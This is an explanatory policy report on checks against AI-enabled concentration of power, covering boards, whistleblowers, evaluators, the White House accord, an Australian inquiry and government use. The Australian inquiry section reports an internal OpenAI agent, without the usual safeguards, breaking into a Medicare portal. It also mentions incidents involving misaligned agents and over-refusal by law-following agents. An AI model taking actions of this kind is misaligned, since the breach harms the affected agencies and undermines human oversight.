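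A board's power to dismiss the chief executive depends in practice on how much support each side has. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned within days because most of the staff threatened to leave. If obedient AI did most of a company's work, such a threat would matter much less, whether the staff backed the board or the chief executive. Boards are even weaker where a founder controls most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to order an outside review of the August risk report but didn't use it.

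**Whistleblower protection.** California's SB 53 prohibits developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. Companies cannot opt out of this protection, but lawmakers could repeal it.

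The act's whistleblower protections have large gaps when leaders are the ones misusing AI. They cover only employees whose job is to deal with critical safety risks, so an engineer who discovered the boss's private training run would have to rely on California's general protection for people who report lawbreaking. The definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks, it also requires that the model acted without meaningful human oversight, so an executive who personally directed a model to break into a rival's network would probably fall outside that definition. The act protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to an outside safety group.

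A developer could test these safeguards together by giving a trusted team the chief executive's permissions and checking whether it can access a model that has no safeguards without leaving a record that anyone else would see. Forethought recommends a similar exercise but doesn't specify whose permissions the team should start with. No developer seems to have published such a test.

### Restricted releases in 2026

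Exclusive access already exists in a mild form. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so they could fix their software first. In September, OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests, and gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking ability.

This decision makes sense for defence and matches the table's advice on hacking. A criminal who buys a subscription gets a weaker tool, while the people who maintain widely used software get a head start. But it also leaves a private company with a tool that most governments don't have, and lets the company choose who else may use it. The company's own staff keep access, and as far as the public knows, no outside body monitors how they use it. The arrangement therefore follows Forethought's advice to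 help defenders first, but not its advice to have several parties watching.

Nobody has reported that leaders at either company misused these models. The advantage is also temporary if competitors or open models catch up within months. The advantage would be more worrying if it grew, or if officials began deciding which companies got early access and used that power to reward their friends.

Each additional organisation with access to a restricted model is another possible way in for unauthorised users, as the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview through a contractor showed. Companies could reduce the concentration of power without adding users by publishing the criteria for access and the number of organisations that have it, and by letting an auditor see how their own staff use the full version. The audits would matter most, because staff are the only users whose conduct nobody outside the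 company can check.

### Secrecy and scrutiny

In the earlier example of a secret training method, cutting the group who knew it from 40 people to 15 reduced the yearly chance of a leak from 18 to 7 percent. If each of those people also has a 5 percent chance of noticing and reporting misuse by the person in charge, the same cut lowers the chance that anyone reports it from 87 to 54 percent. These figures are guesses, but removing people lowers both chances whatever the exact numbers, because each person removed is a possible spy and a possible witness.

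OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, shows how hard it can be to tell a leak from legitimate contact with an outside researcher. The Wall Street Journal names Ryan Greenblatt, who had proposed upload limits two years earlier, as the suspected recipient of the leak. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with him to disappear. An insider-threat programme would treat that as a warning sign. But Greenblatt was helping METR examine the logs of the Hugging Face attack at the time, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation.

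Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR but didn't say what he had done, according to an NPR report carried by KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that the three fired researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the press, and all three deny sharing confidential information. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

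A similar dispute followed Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Korbak wants companies to write down what employees may tell auditors, so that staff know what is allowed. This would take little effort and would help the security team as much as the researchers, because an employee who broke a written rule would have a much weaker excuse.

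Warnings that stay inside a company depend on its leaders to act on them. Twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October about the dismissals. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the letter, two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers also asked OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. OpenAI said that in a replay its new monitors had flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests that the employees' warning was worth acting on, though a monitor that catches an attack is easier to build once the attack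 is known.

Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that companies decide how much of this the public hears. Outside evaluators could change that if they had enough access and the freedom to publish. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received equipment, office space and internal tools. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

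METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) three weeks later. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on missing evidence. This is better than leaving the gaps unmarked, but readers have to trust METR's judgement. In a separate pilot, OpenAI also redacted some of METR's findings.

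This compromise should work better for detecting misuse by leaders than for tracking the pace of research. The evidence of how fast research is moving is often the research itself. An auditor looking for misuse mainly needs to know who used which model, whether its safeguards were on, and how much computing the work took. Anthropic considers information about computing commercially sensitive, but a company could show those records to an auditor without revealing how it trains its models.

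Countries face the same choice. Nevo wants government-owned sites to protect the best models from foreign states. Davidson and his co-authors accept that one central project could improve security, but they advise against it unless other risks require it. No rival developer would be left to check the project's models for hidden loyalties, and every ministry would depend on one supplier. If a government builds such a project anyway, they want the legislature, the courts and ideally allied countries to oversee it.

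### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly call the coup argument speculative, because it relies on AI that can replace soldiers and researchers, and experiments have so far planted only narrow loyalties in small models. Competition is also a check for now, since several developers have models of similar strength. The main reason to act early is that, as Davidson and his co-authors argue, leaders will accept limits more readily while nobody knows who will end up ahead than when one of them could gain by refusing. Logs and split keys are also useful against theft and ordinary fraud, so a company that adopted them would lose little if no coup were ever attempted. The case for acting early is much weaker for expensive or disruptive measures, such as giving outsiders a veto over research.

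Another objection is that the argument exaggerates what concentrated power can do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* argues that concentrated power alone doesn't establish that catastrophe will follow, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the mechanisms for correcting it fail. Forethought's explanation is that those mechanisms consist of people who can refuse to cooperate, and AI could replace them. This is convincing for a company whose staff have all been replaced. For a country, it depends on many separate decisions, above all whether armies replace soldiers with robots, and courts, voters and rival states could interfere with any of these decisions.

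Leaders could cause less dramatic harms in fewer steps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, treats the concentration of power and wealth among those who control AI as a separate risk. Participants described large companies squeezing out smaller ones and poorer countries falling behind. A company that used its best unreleased model to beat its competitors would fit that description, even if it didn't break into any computer systems.

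The hardest objection to answer is that the people these rules are meant to restrain also write them. Most of the safeguards above are company policies, and the White House accord on outside auditors is voluntary. Davidson and his co-authors reply that many people would abuse power only if it were easy, so even a removable barrier would stop some of them. For example, an executive who has to ask the security team to delete a log creates a witness. This argument applies to opportunists, but restraining a determined leader depends on safeguards that someone else controls, such as a state law, a cloud provider's records, or an outsider's share of a key.

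## Public control over how deployed systems are used

Public bodies can hold some of the safeguards that a company's own leaders can't remove. Democratic oversight of an AI system depends on three powers: deciding what the system may do, seeing what it does, and stopping or changing it. A city council uses the first when it bans a police tool, an auditor uses the second when reading a system's logs, and a regulator uses the third when it orders a model off the market. Having only one or two of these powers leaves gaps, because a rule that outsiders can't check is easy to break, and an evaluator who finds a problem may only be able to write about it.

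| Mechanism | Who decides | Who can see | Who can stop or change the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published behaviour rules | The company | Anyone can compare the rules with a public model's answers | The company |
| Public-input exercises | The company, with advice from participants | Usually only the company | The company |
| Evaluators inside companies | The company | The evaluators, within agreed limits | The company |
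| White House accord | The companies | An outside auditor and a board committee | The company and its board |
| Parliamentary inquiry | Nobody directly; it recommends | The committee, as far as witnesses cooperate | Parliament, if it passes a law |
| Government contract | The agency and the supplier, within the law | The agency, and partly the supplier | Either side, by ending the contract |

### Who writes the rules of behaviour

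Several developers publish documents that set out how their models should behave. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024, and Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution. The Model Spec ranks instructions, with OpenAI's rules first, then those of the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. For example, an airline can restrict its assistant to travel questions, and passengers can't lift that restriction, but the airline can't override OpenAI's rules. Under Anthropic's 2026 constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

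These documents give the public something to check a model against. After the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025, xAI started publishing the prompt, so readers can now see at least the official version. But the company writes the rules, can change them at any time, and may not apply them to every model. Anthropic says its constitution is for general-access models and that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it, so a citizen who reads it can't be sure how a version built for a ministry would behave.

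### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. Participants voted on one another's statements and could add new ones, casting about 38,000 votes on more than 1,100 statements. The organisers kept the statements that had support across the different opinion groups, turned them into a constitution, and trained a small model on it.

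About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The public version put more weight on impartiality and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. The resulting model did about as well as a comparison model in language and mathematics, and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

The experiment showed that public input can produce a usable set of rules without making the model worse, but it gave participants little power. Each cast about 35 votes and so judged only a small part of the list, while Anthropic chose the question and decided how to use the answers in training. The company later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

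OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025, comparing the views of more than 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec. Participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't, though the company again decided which disagreements to act on.

Taiwan's government gave participants more influence. In 2024 its digital ministry brought together about 450 randomly chosen citizens to discuss online scams, including advertisements that used faked images of famous people. Their proposals, including making platforms liable for these advertisements, contributed to a law passed that year. It probably helped that the subject was narrower than the whole behaviour of a chatbot, but the main difference was that a legislature could bind the companies.

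### Evaluators inside companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the furthest along of those publicly known. METR's staff can see a great deal inside Anthropic, but they can't delay a release or order a change, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

An Australian parliamentary committee on AI has proposed a stronger version. It wrote to the prime minister on 12 October asking the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that the committee's final report calls for "employee-like access" and suggests that companies training models abroad could meet the requirement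 through the international network of AI safety institutes. Under such a law, a company couldn't remove the evaluators when it disliked their findings.

Each mandatory evaluator would be another insider, and the SL5 draft would keep one who answers to a foreign government away from the weights or under escort. Evaluators would also depend on the government that sent them, which might not want to embarrass a company whose investment it wanted. Publishing their findings, with someone other than the company or the minister deciding what to redact, would reduce that risk.

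### The White House accord

The US government has so far chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump described as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

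Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Technical controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from breaking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets faults fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs.

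Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. As the article describes them, none of the four layers gives Congress, a regulator or the public a right to read the auditor's findings. No one can enforce the accord in court.

Little had happened under the accord by early December. On 3 December officials met the six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) and set deadlines. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors could therefore start work up to a month before the standards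 they are supposed to check are in place.

The dates are still an improvement, because a journalist or a member of Congress can now ask in January whether each company has hired an auditor. A separate federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February.

### The Australian inquiry

An incident involving OpenAI gave Australia reason to seek firmer controls. In June 2026 the company assigned an internal AI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to OpenAI, the agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company found no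 evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

In November, the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and they show how slowly the news spread. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and are in Australian time.

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
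| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for public security tips at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials have been told | 92 |

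OpenAI accounts for 83 of those 92 days and the government for nine. A legal deadline for companies would have dealt with OpenAI's delay, and a named person to call would have dealt with much of the government's.

Parliament's two houses had set up a committee on 20 August, before the breach became public, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner" and had waited because it wanted to understand the facts. He agreed that nobody might have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

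Australia learned what the agent had done because OpenAI chose to search its records and report what it found. OpenAI told the committee that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to have its own models search about 50 petabytes of records for more incidents. No outside evaluator could read that much, so independent evaluators would need their own search tools and the right to choose what to search for.

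At the hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic also said they would welcome mandatory reporting. Anthropic said it had searched for similar breaches of Australian government systems and found none, and that it would report any such breach within days. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors training runs in real time, which had let it alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

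The committee's scrutiny had limits too. Sam Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor, wrote that he was disappointed the members hadn't asked Kwon harder questions, and the deputy chair later demanded to know why Walsh hadn't supplied some, according to Brookes's *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (2026). The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports an accusation that the government vetted the committee's October letter before its release. If ministers did shape this advice to them, the letter is weaker evidence of what the committee thought.

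The inquiry moved policy quickly all the same. On 10 November the government said it would legislate mandatory protections for companies with the most advanced models, and a new regulator with "significant penalties" to enforce them. Companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation
- report incidents rapidly
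- publish safety and security frameworks
- follow updated rules as the technology changes

Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement came without a draft law, a start date or a test for which models it would cover. The government aims to legislate in 2027. The committee's final report followed with 46 non-binding recommendations, including clear deadlines for incident reports and a permanent parliamentary committee on AI.

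The hardest choice left for the drafters is how to treat a company that reports itself. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reports that a separate government review of the breach recommended considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop a model doing harm. Such an offence would give companies a reason not to search their old records carefully. The committee therefore wants limited-use protection, which would stop regulators from using a company's mandatory report to punish it but still let them investigate independently. The government's announcement didn't address this, although the review the government accepted recommends exploring ways to protect people who report. Protecting prompt reports and heavily penalising late ones would fit the Medicare case best, since the delay damaged public trust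 as much as the breach did.

### When the government is the user

Governments also use these systems, and when they do, the body that should oversee the company needs oversight too. In July 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Talks with Anthropic over terms later broke down. According to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, Anthropic wanted assurances that the department wouldn't use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, while the department wanted to be able to use the models for all lawful purposes.

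In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly called Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label more often applied to companies linked to foreign adversaries. The department made the designation formal in early March. Military contractors must now certify that they don't use Claude in their defense work, but they can use it for other work, and other federal agencies can use it too.

The department argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces operate. In its view, a supplier that can withhold a tool during an operation has a veto that voters never gave it, and lives may be at stake. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed the appeals court that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation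 as a breach of its terms. The department also feared that Anthropic might alter the model to block work it disapproved of, which from the department's perspective would make the supplier an insider threat.

Anthropic argues that a company may decline to sell its product for some uses, and that the government is punishing Anthropic for doing so. In asking for a rehearing, it said the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A phrase like "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does, and surveillance law was largely written before software could read millions of people's messages and summarise each person's life.

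The courts have split because the department relied on two statutes. In August a federal judge in California found the designation under one statute unlawful. On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions" but held that the statute applies to a company's conduct regardless of its motive, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge read the statute as requiring malicious intent.

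Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians then asked the full court to rehear the case, while a think tank aligned with Trump asked it not to. On 18 November, the government also opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argues that the court will probably grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

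Neither court has decided who should set the limits, because the case depends on what two procurement laws mean. The department has good reason not to depend on a supplier that might object mid-operation, and it can address that concern by buying from someone else. Barring contractors from using the product goes further and warns every other supplier. But Anthropic's limits aren't democratic either, since its executives chose them, and the next company's executives may choose none. Congress could settle the matter by writing the limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into law, which would make both sides' arguments much weaker.

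#### Buying from several suppliers

A government with several suppliers doesn't have to accept one company's terms, and it can use one developer's model to check another's for hidden loyalties. But having several suppliers also makes refusal a weaker safeguard. If each of four suppliers had an even chance of refusing some questionable use, and they decided independently, all four would refuse only about 6 percent of the time, so the government would nearly always find a willing supplier. To be effective, limits on use therefore have to bind the government itself.

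#### Courts and legislatures

The Defense Department's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't ban such weapons, and the department, which wrote the directive, can change it. Congress could pass a stricter rule or refuse to fund a system, but only if members know the system exists.

Outside checks have also worked on police. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in England ruled against South Wales Police over its use of cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The judges found that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras, and that the force hadn't done enough to check the software for bias. In late 2022 San Francisco's elected supervisors voted to let police use robots with lethal force in extreme cases, then reversed the decision about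 a week later after public protest.

The lawsuit in Wales and the vote in San Francisco both worked as checks because people knew what the police were doing. The man who sued knew that cameras had scanned him, and San Francisco voted in public. If a classified system picks someone out for surveillance, that person may never find out and so be unable to sue.

The EU's AI Act requires police to get approval from a judge or an independent authority before using live facial recognition in public, which is allowed for only a few purposes. In an emergency they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete what they collected. The Act doesn't apply to military or national security uses.

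### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Another proposal would build the check into the AI itself. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when users order them, and that governments should insist on this for agents that exercise public power. The law could give agents duties without treating them as people with rights.

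Suppose a police chief tells an AI agent to read the private messages of people organising a legal protest. The agent asks for the warrant, and because there isn't one, it refuses and records the request where an inspector outside the police can see it. A human officer might do the same, and the argument on coups depends on how much protection the public loses when obedient software replaces such officers.

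The difficulty is deciding who interprets the law. Lawyers disagree, for example, about whether an agency may buy location data that it would need a warrant to demand. If the developer trains the agent to answer such questions, a company ends up deciding what the government may do, which was the Defense Department's complaint about Anthropic. If the agency's own lawyers supply the answer, the agent will approve whatever they approve. A narrower rule would follow military law, which requires soldiers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, such as orders to shoot prisoners. In doubtful cases, agents would follow the order and refer it to an independent lawyer or court. This rule would stop atrocities more reliably than it would protect privacy, because much of the surveillance that worries critics is of doubtful legality.

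The proposal can't fully solve the problem of bad laws. A leader who controls the legislature can change the law first, and law-following agents will then carry out the new law more faithfully than reluctant officials would have. Under the proposal, such a leader would still have to act openly and in advance, which gives opponents time to respond. Developers could also train agents to refuse some lawful orders, as Anthropic's constitution requires for illegitimate seizures of power, but the company would then be making the moral judgements again.

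The strongest practical objection to letting AI agents refuse unlawful orders is that they might refuse lawful ones in an emergency. If an agent wrongly judged one lawful order in a thousand to be unlawful, a force that gave 10,000 orders a day would face ten wrong refusals daily. These might well happen at the same time, because copies of one model make the same mistakes. An enemy could also feed an agent forged documents that made a lawful order look like a crime. Commanders would therefore need an override, but a leader planning a coup would use it immediately. One compromise, based on the EU's rule for police cameras, is an override that takes effect at once, automatically notifies a court, and lapses unless a judge approves it within a day. This would work better for responding to a missile attack than for stopping a coup, which might be over by then.

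A government that can retrain the model can also train out its refusals, so inspectors would need to fingerprint the approved weights, check that deployed copies match, and send the agents unlawful test orders without the knowledge of anyone in the chain of command. None of these checks has a track record in live use. Judging from the Anthropic case, governments dislike even occasional refusals, so a legislature would probably have to impose the rule.

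### Joint and multinational control

Some proposals would change who owns the most powerful systems. Legislators would vote every year on the budget of a government-run project of the kind Nevo wants, which would give them a form of control they lack over private companies. Sharing control among several countries is meant to keep any one country's leader from redirecting such a project alone.

CERN, the European physics laboratory, is a common model. Twelve states founded it in 1954, and each member has one vote in its council however much it pays. *MAGIC* (2023), a proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, goes much further and would ban development of the most advanced AI everywhere except at one multinational body.

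William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought have pointed to Intelsat, which the United States and its allies created in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members voted in proportion to their investment, and an American company held about 61 percent of the votes at the start. That made the arrangement acceptable to the United States, which had the technology, so it looks more achievable than CERN's equal votes. Under a similar arrangement for AI, the leading country could outvote its partners on most questions, so they would gain more insight into the project than power to block its decisions.

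The closest precedent for banning everyone else from developing advanced AI is a failed proposal from 1946. The United States offered to hand control of dangerous atomic work to an international authority with inspection powers, but would keep its own bombs until the system was running. The Soviet Union, which was building a bomb, refused. A country behind in AI would have similar reasons to distrust an offer from the leading country, and stolen model weights would be easier to hide than a uranium plant.

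Security is another obstacle to multinational oversight. Partner countries can't oversee a project without sending people into it, and every member state's intelligence service would have an interest in who goes. The project would have to either drop ISL5's rule that one country's government clears everyone with access, or keep its foreign staff away from the work they are supposed to oversee.

Countries without a leading developer can gain some influence in less ambitious ways. Australia's security agencies want foreign companies to train models there so that the government gains "access and influence", and the parliamentary committee recommends that agencies get early access to any models trained there. The committee also recorded evidence that export controls and suppliers' decisions can cut off access even between close allies. It therefore recommends building the skill to adapt models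 whose weights are public. A copy of such a model would keep working if a foreign supplier or government cut off access to other models, though it would probably be less capable.
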